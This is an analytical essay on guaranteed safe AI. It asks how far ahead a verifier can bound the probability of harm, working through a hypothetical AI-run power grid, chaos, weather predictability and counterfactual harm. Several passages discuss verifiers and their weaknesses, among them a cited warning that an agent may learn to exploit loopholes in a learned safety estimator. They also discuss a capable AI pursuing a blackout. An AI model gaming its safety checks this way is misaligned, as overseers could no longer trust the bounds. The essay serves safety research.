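# How far ahead the probability of harm from an AI system can be bounded

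## What does it mean to bound the probability of harm over a period of time?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe in the way engineers try to make bridges and aircraft safe. Under these proposals, a developer must show that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit before anyone deploys the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and gave it a common structure. The paper uses bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

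Both figures would mean nothing without the period of time they cover. The same is true of a bound on the probability that an AI system causes harm. A promise that the system will probably do no harm in the next minute is easy to make. The same promise for the next thirty years needs a mathematical model whose predictions are still useful that far ahead, and predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. At some point the promise stops being informative, and it is hard to determine when.

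### The three parts of a guarantee

For example, an AI might balance a power grid by deciding every few seconds which power stations increase their output and which batteries discharge, so that supply matches demand. The harm to avoid is a large blackout. All figures for this grid are hypothetical.

A guarantee for such an AI has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs change the world, including uncertainties such as how fast a gas turbine responds, how clouds move solar output, and how often a transformer fails. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes count as harm and how probable they are allowed to be. For the grid, it might require that the probability of 100,000 homes losing power for over an hour stay below one in ten thousand. The *verifier* is a procedure that proves or bounds how well the AI meets the specification,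 relative to the world model.

The formal definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues has no separate term for time. Their world model covers a single step: it takes one state of the world and one action and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. The specification assigns a value between zero and one to the AI's whole way of acting within that model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. Whoever writes the specification therefore decides how many steps count. Counting more steps makes the world model harder to build, because it should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. For a power grid, a specification for the next hour needs a model of turbines, demand and approaching weather, while one for thirty years needs a model of power stations not yet built, electric cars and probably energy policy.

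Testing an AI system gives evidence about its failure rate only under conditions like those of the test. If a car drives a million miles without an intervention, that is some evidence that it fails less than once per million miles in similar conditions. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and that the inputs to an AI system are likely to drift over long periods anyway. They argue that testing is poorly suited to long-term guarantees and that an explicit model is better. How much better depends on how far ahead the model can predict accurately.

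### Harm by a date and harm on a date

A *harm bound* is a number p together with the claim that the probability of harm within a stated period does not exceed it:

P(harm by time T) ≤ p

The probability of harm within a period T can only stay level or rise as T grows, because a blackout in the first week is also a blackout in the first year. A better controller slows the rise but can't make the probability fall. After a year without a blackout, the operators may well calculate a lower probability for the remaining years, but that probability is conditional on the first year having passed safely and doesn't measure the risk over the whole period.

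The steepness of the curve depends on the *hazard rate*, the probability of harm in the next unit of time given that none has occurred yet. If h₁ is the hazard rate on day one and h₂ the rate on day two, the probability of no harm in T days is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T), and the probability of harm by day T is one minus that product. If the hazard rate is constant, the probability of harm approaches one as T grows, however small the rate. The curve flattens out below one only if the hazard rate keeps falling fast enough for the sum of all future rates to be finite. High rates bring the probability close to one quickly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that a 10% probability of harm per action comes to about 93% over 25 actions.

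The probability of harm *at* time T is a different quantity. Suppose the grid has a hazard rate of one in 100,000 per day, each blackout lasts six hours, and the risk then returns to its previous level.

| Time T | Probability of a blackout by T | Probability that a blackout is in progress at T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.01% | 0.00025% |
| 1 year | 0.36% | 0.00025% |
| 30 years | 10.4% | 0.00025% |
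| 300 years | 66.5% | 0.00025% |

An operator who quoted the right-hand column for a date thirty years away would be accurate but would omit a one-in-ten chance of a blackout before then.

Many proofs concern the state of a system at a given moment, so it is easy to mistake a bound at one moment for a bound over a period. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, asks for certificates that if condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a given range. If B is "the lights are on", the certificate bounds the probability that they are on at t₁, but not the probability of a blackout before then. To cover the whole period, one can add a flag to the model's state that flips at the first blackout and never flips back, and define B as "the flag has not flipped". The thesis states its overall goal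 in this stronger form, as a limit on the probability that the whole trajectory is unsafe.

### Three lengths of time

The *safety horizon* is the whole period that a harm bound has to cover. For the grid, this might be the thirty years during which the operator plans to use the AI. When the operator renews the guarantee repeatedly, the *window* is the shorter period that each verification covers, perhaps an hour. People choose both the horizon and the window.

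The *predictability horizon* is the time beyond which a model's predictions of a given quantity are no better than the quantity's *base rate*, the long-run frequency one would use without any knowledge of the present state. Nobody can choose this horizon, although better sensors and better models can extend it. Because it depends on both the model and the quantity, a single power grid has many predictability horizons. The output of one wind farm may be unpredictable after some days, while average winter demand stays fairly predictable for years.

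Problems arise when the safety horizon is by far the longer of the two. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again. This shortens the period each proof has to cover, but people still depend on the grid for thirty years.

### When a bound is uninformative

A harm bound can be true but useless, most obviously when it exceeds the permitted limit. Dalrymple uses a limit of one in ten thousand in a sample specification, which counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. If the same limit applied to every blackout on the hypothetical grid, the AI's bound would stay within it for ten days and exceed it on the eleventh. The full-year bound of 0.36% still rules out higher probabilities, and a regulator with looser standards might accept it, but a verifier applying the stricter limit would have to reject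 it.

As the period gets longer, the bound approaches one. A *vacuous bound* is so close to one that it excludes nothing. Some formulas even give bounds above one, which any probability satisfies. One of the bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove divides by the product of two small numbers: the tolerated chance that the bound fails, and the weight that the system gave to the true theory of the world before it saw any data. If these are 5% and one in a thousand, dividing by their product multiplies the result by 20,000. Bengio and colleagues note that such a bound can be much larger than one.

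Even a low bound gives no guidance if it is the same for every action the AI might take. Suppose the model puts the probability of a blackout within five years at 3%, whichever power stations the AI runs this afternoon. The operator learns something about the grid, but the verifier cannot use the 3% to tell a careful decision from a reckless one. If handing the grid back to human engineers also yields 3%, the figure gives no reason to choose either the AI or the engineers. The bound is likely to be the same for all options when their effects fade well before the period ends. Decisions with lasting effects, such as how much spare capacity to keep, may still change it.

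### Averages, worst cases and estimates

The size of the bound depends heavily on how the world model represents what its builders do not know. Under *Bayesian uncertainty*, they can assign a probability to each possibility and average over them. *Knightian uncertainty* means they cannot assign a single probability to each possibility. Modellers represent it with a set of possible models, and a guarantee has to hold for every model in the set.

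The two treatments can give opposite results. Suppose three models of how attackers might behave put the yearly probability of a blackout at 0.1%, 0.2% and 3%, and the limit is 1%. An analyst who gives the models weights of 60%, 30% and 10% gets an average of 0.42%, so the AI meets the limit. A colleague who sees no basis for any weights must use the highest figure, 3%, so the AI fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent both kinds of uncertainty. They suggest defining a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check that the specification holds for all of them, so that no one has to predict what a particular person will do.

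Bengio and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm that any member gives is therefore at least as high as the true one. Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues keep only those that are plausible enough given the data and use the highest probability of harm among them. This bound holds with high probability, provided that the true theory was among the candidates from the start and the plausibility cut-off is low enough.

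This caution can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns, as the paper's experiment shows. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and the episode ended in an "explosion" whenever a reward exceeded a threshold. When the guardrail kept a wide set of theories, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With a narrow set, it allowed almost every action and explosions were frequent. We can infer little from a toy problem of 25 steps about where the balance would fall on a real grid. But the tradeoff should get worse over long periods, since models that give similar predictions for tomorrow can give very different ones for the middle of the century.

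A verifier may produce a *sound* bound, which is a number that the true probability, within the world model, never exceeds, or only an estimate of one. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Dalrymple et al.) ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and places sound bounds at level 9, just below proofs concise enough for a human to check. Methods at level 6 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and those at level 8 can also state how much they have left uncovered after a finite run. The paper treats level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee, although its definition leaves room for estimates that converge as computation increases.

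An estimate can be too high or too low. At the hazard rate above, simulating the hypothetical grid for 1,000 separate years would produce three or four blackouts on average. About one such batch in forty would contain none, and a careless verifier would then report a risk of zero. A worse error is possible when a neural network estimates the bound. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing the actions may learn to find loopholes in the estimator. A sound bound avoids these errors, but not errors in the world model. If the model omits ice on power lines, even a flawless proof about the model does not establish a bound for the actual grid.

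### Predictable in principle

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. An AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate enough models are possible. Every safety strategy also rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

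These arguments are reasonable, but they have limits. Including the uncertainty keeps the guarantee from being overconfident, but over a long enough period the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. The argument from dangerous plans doesn't cover accidents, such as a blackout that nobody planned. And reliable success doesn't always require long foresight, since an AI can correct its course along the way.

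The Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, set out to demonstrate AI systems with quantitative guarantees in real applications. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted these applications to be "predictable in principle", by which he meant "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". His candidates included real-time power dispatch, long-term planning of the transmission network, and weather prediction, although weather is the textbook case of such sensitivity. The list makes sense only if one considers how far ahead each application needs predictions, and of which quantity.

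The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, which made a dedicated machine-learning team look much less valuable. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI*, a rewritten thesis under the old title, that ARIA had moved the £18 million once meant for that team's work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She made cybersecurity the first field of application. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with total funding of £22 million, and ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems. A proof about software needs a model of code and hardware, but not of the weather. Ammann still hopes to apply the tools to grid balancing later, where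 the forecasting problem would remain.

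## How quickly does chaos destroy a prediction?

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Its rules may be simple and deterministic, but nobody can measure the starting state exactly, so a prediction fails once the initial error has grown large enough to matter. Weather is the best-studied example. It also affects the hypothetical power grid, since wind and sunshine determine part of the supply and storms can bring down lines.

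### The horizon formula

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. One is the real state and the other is the measured state. As long as the distance stays small, it grows in proportion to its size, as a debt does under compound interest. After time t it is

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which small errors grow. Formally, it is the limit of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) as first the initial distance δ₀ goes to zero and then the time t goes to infinity. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic and errors double every 0.69/λ units of time. If λ is negative, errors die out.

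Let Δ be the largest error that the user of the prediction can tolerate. The prediction is useful until the error reaches Δ, so the time T at which it fails satisfies δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Prediction time grows only logarithmically with measurement precision. If errors double every day and the tolerable error is a thousand times the initial one, a prediction lasts about ten days. Instruments that are a thousand times more precise extend it to about twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to about thirty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes these as logarithmic returns, and they apply to any forecaster, however intelligent.

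The formula holds only while errors are small. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) notes that, strictly, both δ₀ and Δ have to be infinitesimal. In a simple system, they must be much smaller than the range over which the system moves. Once the error approaches that range, which happens roughly at the predictability horizon, it stops growing because the predicted state is as wrong as a randomly chosen one.

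### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used pinball to argue that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent machine. Its analysis (Heninger, 2023) simplifies the table to three round disks at the corners of a triangle, with no friction or slope. The goal is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the edge faces slightly different directions. If the disk has radius R, these directions differ by at least the distance between the balls divided by R. After the bounce, the balls' paths differ by twice this angle, because each ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived. By the time the balls have travelled a distance L to the next disk, the gap between them has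 grown by a factor of at least 2L/R. For disks of 2 cm radius that stand 5 cm apart, this factor is at least five.

An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or about 244 million, so it grows to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the disk in the centre, the other misses it.

In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If the tolerable error is 2 cm, the prediction lasts at most this long:

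| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.1 µm (a thousand times smaller) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nm (the size of an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement adds only about four bounces. Nobody can go much beyond the last row, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

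### When better measurement stops helping

Apart from such physical limits, the horizon formula allows predictions of any length if the measurements are precise enough. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in certain fluids with motion on many scales, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, and that making the initial difference smaller can't lengthen this time. Valadão and colleagues point out that this contradicts the essence of the formula.

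The atmosphere contains eddies of all sizes, from gusts of a few metres to storms a thousand kilometres wide. According to *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024), Lorenz suggested that the time an error takes to spread between eddies whose sizes differ by a factor of two is roughly proportional to the time those eddies take to turn over. Smaller eddies turn over faster, and in the standard theory of turbulence an eddy of half the size takes 63% as long.

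As a made-up example, suppose an error takes four days to spread from eddies of 500 km to eddies of 1,000 km. The step from 250 to 500 km then takes 2.5 days, the step from 125 to 250 km takes 1.6 days, and so on. The steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only 10.8 days. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* derives a finite limit from the same kind of shrinking series.

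If forecasters measured everything down to about 30 km perfectly, their predictions of the largest eddies would last 9.7 days. Measuring down to 1 km would add one day, and measuring down to the smallest imaginable eddy would add less than three hours beyond that.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz meant this finite limit, rather than ordinary sensitivity to the starting state, when he spoke of the butterfly whose wings might set off a tornado. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* in Physics Today, his better-known 1963 model cannot show this limit because its equations do not describe how flows of different sizes interact.

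The limit exists only if small eddies turn over faster than large ones. If the flow's energy falls off steeply enough towards small scales, small eddies turn over no faster, so the steps stop getting shorter and the sum grows without bound. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that scientists widely accept the theory but not the model behind it. The main objection is that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that fits them poorly.

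Real air also has a smallest eddy, because viscosity damps anything smaller. Below that size the exponential formula applies again, but λ is very large. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies of up to a kilometre, the scaling laws that Valadão and colleagues use give a 1/λ of about three milliseconds. Measuring ten times more precisely at that scale would extend the prediction by about seven milliseconds.

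### How far ahead is the weather predictable?

The traditional limit for weather forecasts is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though many people credit Lorenz. The limit was extrapolated from an early computer model of the global atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days, growing about sevenfold in two weeks. More detailed models have since put it at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and somewhat beyond 20 days in the tropics.

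The two-week limit applies to a smooth, large-scale quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives far shorter limits for other quantities: one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone, and one or two days for rainfall from small and medium-sized weather systems. An operator who wants to know whether a storm will knock out a particular power line has to work with these shorter limits.

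Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a weather model trained on past data instead of built from physical equations, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with a reconstruction of the weather that followed, then repeatedly made small changes to the starting state, calculated to reduce the error. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts had detectable skill for 33 days and, by a common practical standard, stayed useful for 27.5 days.

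Nobody could have issued these forecasts in 2020, because adjusting the starting states requires knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist.

Vonich and Hakim also define predictability differently from earlier studies, which measured how long two nearly identical states take to become as different as two random ones. They measure how far ahead adjusting the starting state still reduces the error. Under this definition, one well-chosen start is enough to show that the weather was predictable. A harm bound, however, has to cover all the starting states that are consistent with the measurements, because nobody knows which one is real.

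Part of the improvement probably came from the adjusted starts compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starts into Pangu-Weather, another learned model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Still, the forecasts did match real weather, and Vonich and Hakim suspect that small eddies affect large weather systems only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly suggested, from simulations of two winter storms, that errors in large-scale features may often limit regional forecasts, rather than errors that spread upwards from the smallest scales alone. If so, better measurements of the large features could extend forecasts considerably.

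### Learned models can understate how fast errors grow

A model like GraphCast probably cannot settle how quickly chaos destroys a prediction. In physics-based weather models, the tiniest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that disturbances of every size grew at the same moderate rate in learned models. They also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and it stayed accurate for 6.5 days into the past, although reversing a system with friction should make small errors grow very rapidly.

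They blame the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. To test this, they used a standard artificial system called Lorenz 96, with eight slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that stand for small eddies. They trained twelve neural networks of identical design on records of the system that varied in completeness. One was trained on only the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times. It forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than the network trained on complete data, but its Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. The network with complete data roughly reproduced the true exponent.

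Pangu-Weather showed a similar tradeoff. Its four versions advance the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. In the one-hour version, disturbances grew almost as they do in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't call this growth the true butterfly effect, partly because the one-hour version produces unrealistic small-scale variation.

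Vonich and Hakim saw the same lack of rapid small-scale growth in GraphCast but interpreted it differently, as a hint that the large-scale atmosphere itself may be less sensitive than the traditional view holds. Both explanations may be partly right. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) mentions both the long predictability and the muted butterfly effect, without using either to dismiss the other.

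For a harm bound, it is safer to assume that a learned world model can forecast well and still understate how fast errors grow. If its exponent is eight times too small, the horizon formula gives a horizon eight times too long. A verifier that slightly varies the starting state to see which outcomes are possible would find too few, and might miss the storm that causes the blackout. A good forecasting record would not reveal the fault, since in the Lorenz 96 experiment the network with the least realistic error growth made better forecasts than the one with the most realistic.

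Developers can compare a learned model's error growth with that of a physics-based one. They can also train models to produce a range of forecasts rather than a single one. In their review, Beucler and colleagues report that these ranges are often well calibrated, but they warn that learned models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which matter most for a blackout.

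### Can anyone know the starting state well enough?

Weather forecasters have data from satellites and measuring stations all over the world. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, argues that nobody will have comparable data for most of the serious threats from AI. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require a detailed description of a human body. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson therefore expects that guarantees about the physical world will cover at best rough approximations, over short periods.

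Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and to treat whatever remains unknown conservatively. Dickson complains that the paper relegates the problem to a footnote and offers no solution, although collecting the data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. This is slightly unfair, because the footnote does name an approach. But the less can be inferred from the data, the more starting states the verifier has to allow for, and the higher the bound becomes.

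Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, replies that engineers can design systems so that verification is possible, rather than having to verify whatever systems they find. For example, no general method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but programmers can write programs for which the proof is easy. His main aim is infrastructure that withstands attacks by AI, with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets.

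Designers can often avoid chaos by choosing systems in which errors shrink. A digital circuit, for example, pulls a slightly wrong voltage back to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. Because small errors don't grow, a proof about the circuit's logic can hold for billions of steps, as long as the hardware works.

Guarantees can also be much narrower than the ones Dickson criticizes. A DNA synthesis machine might come with a proof that it cannot produce certain listed pathogens. Proving this would not require simulating a human body, but the proof would not protect against unlisted pathogens.

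Omohundro's answer is weakest for the parts of the world that nobody designed. The grid's operators can choose its relays and software, but they don't control storms or customers. Even for software alone, proving what a program does is much easier than proving that it will never cause damage elsewhere, because the second proof requires a description of everything the program might affect.

### Steering instead of predicting

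The pinball argument leaves out the player's control of the ball after launch, as Heninger acknowledges. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Heninger thinks they succeed by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table, and that this supports his claim that chaos limits what intelligence can achieve. His critics reply that the example refutes him, because the players reach very high scores even though nobody can predict a dozen free bounces. They conclude that the limit on prediction implies little about the limit on skill.

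The critics are right that control can replace much of the need for prediction. Suppose a robot measures the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and corrects its course after every bounce. The error never exceeds 0.5 mm, however long the game lasts. If the robot corrects only every third bounce, the error reaches 12.5 mm, which is still within the tolerable 20 mm. If it waits for four bounces, the error reaches 62.5 mm and the ball is lost.

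With feedback, the horizon formula gives the longest a controller can wait between corrections. For this robot it is 3.3 bounces, as in the first row of the table. In the same way, experimental fusion reactors hold highly unstable hot plasma in place with magnetic controls that react fast enough to correct it. Sensitivity can also help the controller, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

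Feedback works only if sensors detect the error in time, the correction is strong enough, and the harm has not already happened. A grid controller can make up for a sudden loss of wind power within seconds if its batteries are charged. If they are empty, it would have needed a forecast hours earlier. No controller can divert a hurricane, so operators still depend on prediction and spare capacity for storms.

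### Does a dangerous AI imply a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a world model should include its own uncertainty. In a chaotic system, the predictions of such a model spread over more and more outcomes until only base rates are left. Base rates can remain predictable long after the course of events has become unpredictable, so the resulting bound may be valid and even low, but it no longer helps the verifier choose between actions.

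Every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, so some researchers conclude that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it. This is true up to a point, but strategies differ in how far ahead their assumptions have to hold. To keep a power grid's frequency stable with corrections every few seconds, engineers need to know how far the frequency can drift in those seconds. To prove that a decision taken today will not lead to a blackout in ten years, they need to know vastly more. Feedback still requires a model, but the model can be much simpler.

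Their most ambitious argument starts from an AI that carries out dangerous plans reliably. But an attacker needs much less reliability than a verifier does. A plan that works nine times out of ten is very dangerous, but a model that fails one time in ten is useless for certifying a limit of one in ten thousand, because it fails a thousand times too often.

Steering towards one outcome also takes less prediction than excluding all harmful ones. An attacker needs only one route that works and can avoid those that are hard to predict, as pinball professionals do. The verifier has to consider every route. If a blackout could happen in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, their average probability must be below one in ten million to keep the total below one in ten thousand. Most of these ways may be accidents, which the argument does not cover.

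An attacker can also use feedback. Someone who wants to black out the grid can attack one substation after another until the grid fails, without knowing in advance which attack will succeed. This weakens the argument further, but it also makes the result easier to foresee. A spectator cannot predict a chess champion's moves against a beginner but can safely predict who will win. Likewise, someone who knew that a capable AI was working towards a blackout could expect one without simulating each step. The argument therefore still partly holds for deliberate harm, provided that the world model includes what the AI might be trying to achieve.

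The verifier has an important advantage over a forecaster because it does not have to predict the consequences of every plan. It can reject any plan that leads into situations its model predicts badly and approve only those in which errors stay small or a controller can correct them. How much useful work the AI can still do under this rule depends on the task. It could probably do most of the job of writing and checking software, but an AI that runs a power grid has to act in any weather, including the storms its model predicts worst.

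## When the course of events cannot be predicted, can the probability of harm still be bounded?

The probability of harm can often still be bounded, because a system can be unpredictable step by step and still visit each kind of state with a steady frequency. The logistic map is a simple example. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). From 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.54, 0.994, 0.022 and never settles down.

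Errors double at each step on average (the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2). Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so an initial error of 10⁻⁶ makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps.

Suppose that x above 0.99 counts as harm. Nobody who measures x to six digits can say whether it will exceed 0.99 at step 1,000. But for almost every starting value, the share of steps on which it does so settles at

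P(x > 0.99) = 1 − (2/π) arcsin √0.99 ≈ 6.4%

This base rate holds as well at step one billion as at step 1,000. But the chance that x has exceeded 0.99 *at least once* tends to one as the number of steps grows. For someone who knows nothing about the starting value, that chance is 55% over ten steps, 98% over fifty and 99.98% over a hundred.

### From a base rate to a harm bound

Harm has to be much rarer than 6.4% per step for a bound to be useful. Suppose a chaotic system spends one step in a million in a harmful region. The probability of at least one visit in n steps cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps. This is the *union bound*:

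P(harm within n steps) ≤ n × 10⁻⁶

The bound on the probability of harm stays within one in ten thousand for 100 steps and below one for just under a million. If each step is one minute, the bound stays within one in ten thousand for an hour and forty minutes and becomes uninformative after less than two years. To keep the bound within one in ten thousand for thirty years, the system could spend only about six minutes in every trillion in the harmful region.

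The union bound holds even when the steps are not independent. Multiplying the chances of surviving each step requires independence, and without it can underestimate the probability of harm. In the logistic map, x cannot exceed 0.99 twice within four steps, so its visits above 0.99 are more spread out than independent visits would be. Over ten steps, multiplication gives a 48% chance of at least one visit, while the true figure is 55% and the union bound is 64%.

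When harmful steps come in long runs, the union bound is too pessimistic because it counts every minute of a blackout as a new blackout. If one minute in a million is spent in a blackout and each blackout lasts 100 minutes, a new blackout starts on average once every 100 million minutes. A verifier that counts only these starts can keep the bound on the probability of harm within one in ten thousand for almost seven days, instead of 100 minutes.

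All this assumes that the starting state is a random draw from the long-run distribution. Harm can be far more likely from a particular starting state. If x starts at 0.5, the next value is exactly 1, so harm is certain on the first step. A verifier with partial knowledge of the starting state can still bound the probability of harm if it can show that no region is more than, say, ten times as likely at the start as in the long run. The probability of harm at every later step is then at most ten times the base rate.

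### Ensembles and two kinds of predictability

Weather forecasters deal with partial knowledge by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states that all fit the measurements. If a storm cuts a power line in five of the fifty runs, they put the probability of that at about 10%.

The logistic map shows how such a forecast turns into a base rate. Suppose the measured value is 0.3, give or take 10⁻⁶. At step 3 every member of the ensemble is above 0.99, and at step 4 none is, so the ensemble is far more informative than the base rate. By step 25 the members are scattered over the whole range, with about 6.4% of them above 0.99. The share stays near this base rate from then on, so the measurement no longer improves the forecast.

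Showing that a probability is small takes a very large ensemble of runs. If none of N runs ends in a blackout, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of a blackout is below about 3/N. Getting that limit down to one in ten thousand therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a blackout. Even then, the result is an estimate, not a sound bound, and errors in the model's equations affect every run.

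In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability. The first comes from knowing the present state, as when a satellite image shows a storm approaching. The second comes from knowing the conditions that govern a system's statistics. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next January, but it will very probably be lower than in July, because the sun is lower in the sky in winter. Once the course of events can no longer be predicted, any bound on the probability of harm depends entirely on the second kind.

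### When there is no stable base rate

Predictability of the second kind fails when the conditions change unpredictably. For example, lowering the factor in the logistic map from 4 to 3.95 limits the largest value a step can produce to 3.95/4, or 0.9875, so x never exceeds 0.99. This change of just over 1% reduces the base rate from 6.4% to zero.

The reverse change is more dangerous. Someone could watch the map with the factor at 3.95 for a million steps, see no harm, and estimate a very low base rate. If the factor then drifted up to 4, harm would follow within a few dozen steps. For the power grid, the drifting conditions might be the climate, the number of electric cars, or the skill of attackers. A century of records is little use for estimating the risk from an attack method invented last month.

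Some systems also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the starting state determines which one they settle into. Each pattern has its own base rate of harm, and the average across patterns may not match any of them. If an electricity market can settle into either ample or scarce reserves, the operator needs to know which to expect.

A verifier that can bound the conditions can still bound the probability of harm by using the highest base rate that any plausible condition allows, as with other Knightian uncertainty. For the map, if the factor is known only to lie between 3.9 and 4, the verifier must assume a rate of at least 6.4%. Over thirty years of technology and politics, the highest plausible rate may be so high that the bound is nearly useless.

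### The bound stops distinguishing between actions

Suppose an AI can choose whether the logistic map starts at 0.3 or 0.2. The choice matters over a short period, because x exceeds 0.99 at step 3 if it starts at 0.3 but stays below 0.99 for at least ten steps if it starts at 0.2. At step 1,000, the probability that x exceeds 0.99 is 6.4% for either start, so a bound for that step gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

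Lowering the factor from 4 to 3.95 would still make a difference at step 1,000, because it changes the rules, not just the present state. Spare capacity on the grid has a similarly lasting effect.

A bound on harm *by* a date includes the early steps, but the later ones soon account for most of the risk. On the hypothetical grid, the risk over thirty years is 10.4%. A careful decision that adds a risk of 0.01% today leaves the total at 10.4%, and a decision ten times as risky raises it to 10.5%. It therefore seems natural to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway.

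### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

Dalrymple's example specification does this person by person. In words, it requires

P(someone comes to harm with the AI who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

To check it, the verifier assigns a value to every unknown in the world model and runs the model twice, once with the AI acting and once with the AI doing nothing. If anyone is harmed in the first run but not in the second, that set of values counts as a failure. The total probability of those sets of values must stay below one in ten thousand. Nora Ammann's rewritten thesis of 2026 keeps the comparison with doing nothing as an example of what a specification might require.

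There are good reasons to measure harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A count of deaths would include a patient who died of an incurable disease, even though the doctor did not harm the patient. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) prove that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened must violate basic intuitions in some cases. They also prove that standard learning algorithms that cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment.

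Over a long period, however, the formula has the odd consequence that even a small delay can make an AI fail the specification. Suppose the grid AI charges an electric car a minute later than it otherwise would have. The driver leaves a minute later and slightly changes other people's journeys, and those people change the journeys of still others. After some months, different people have accidents, even if the number of accidents is the same. The AI fails because some of these people would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

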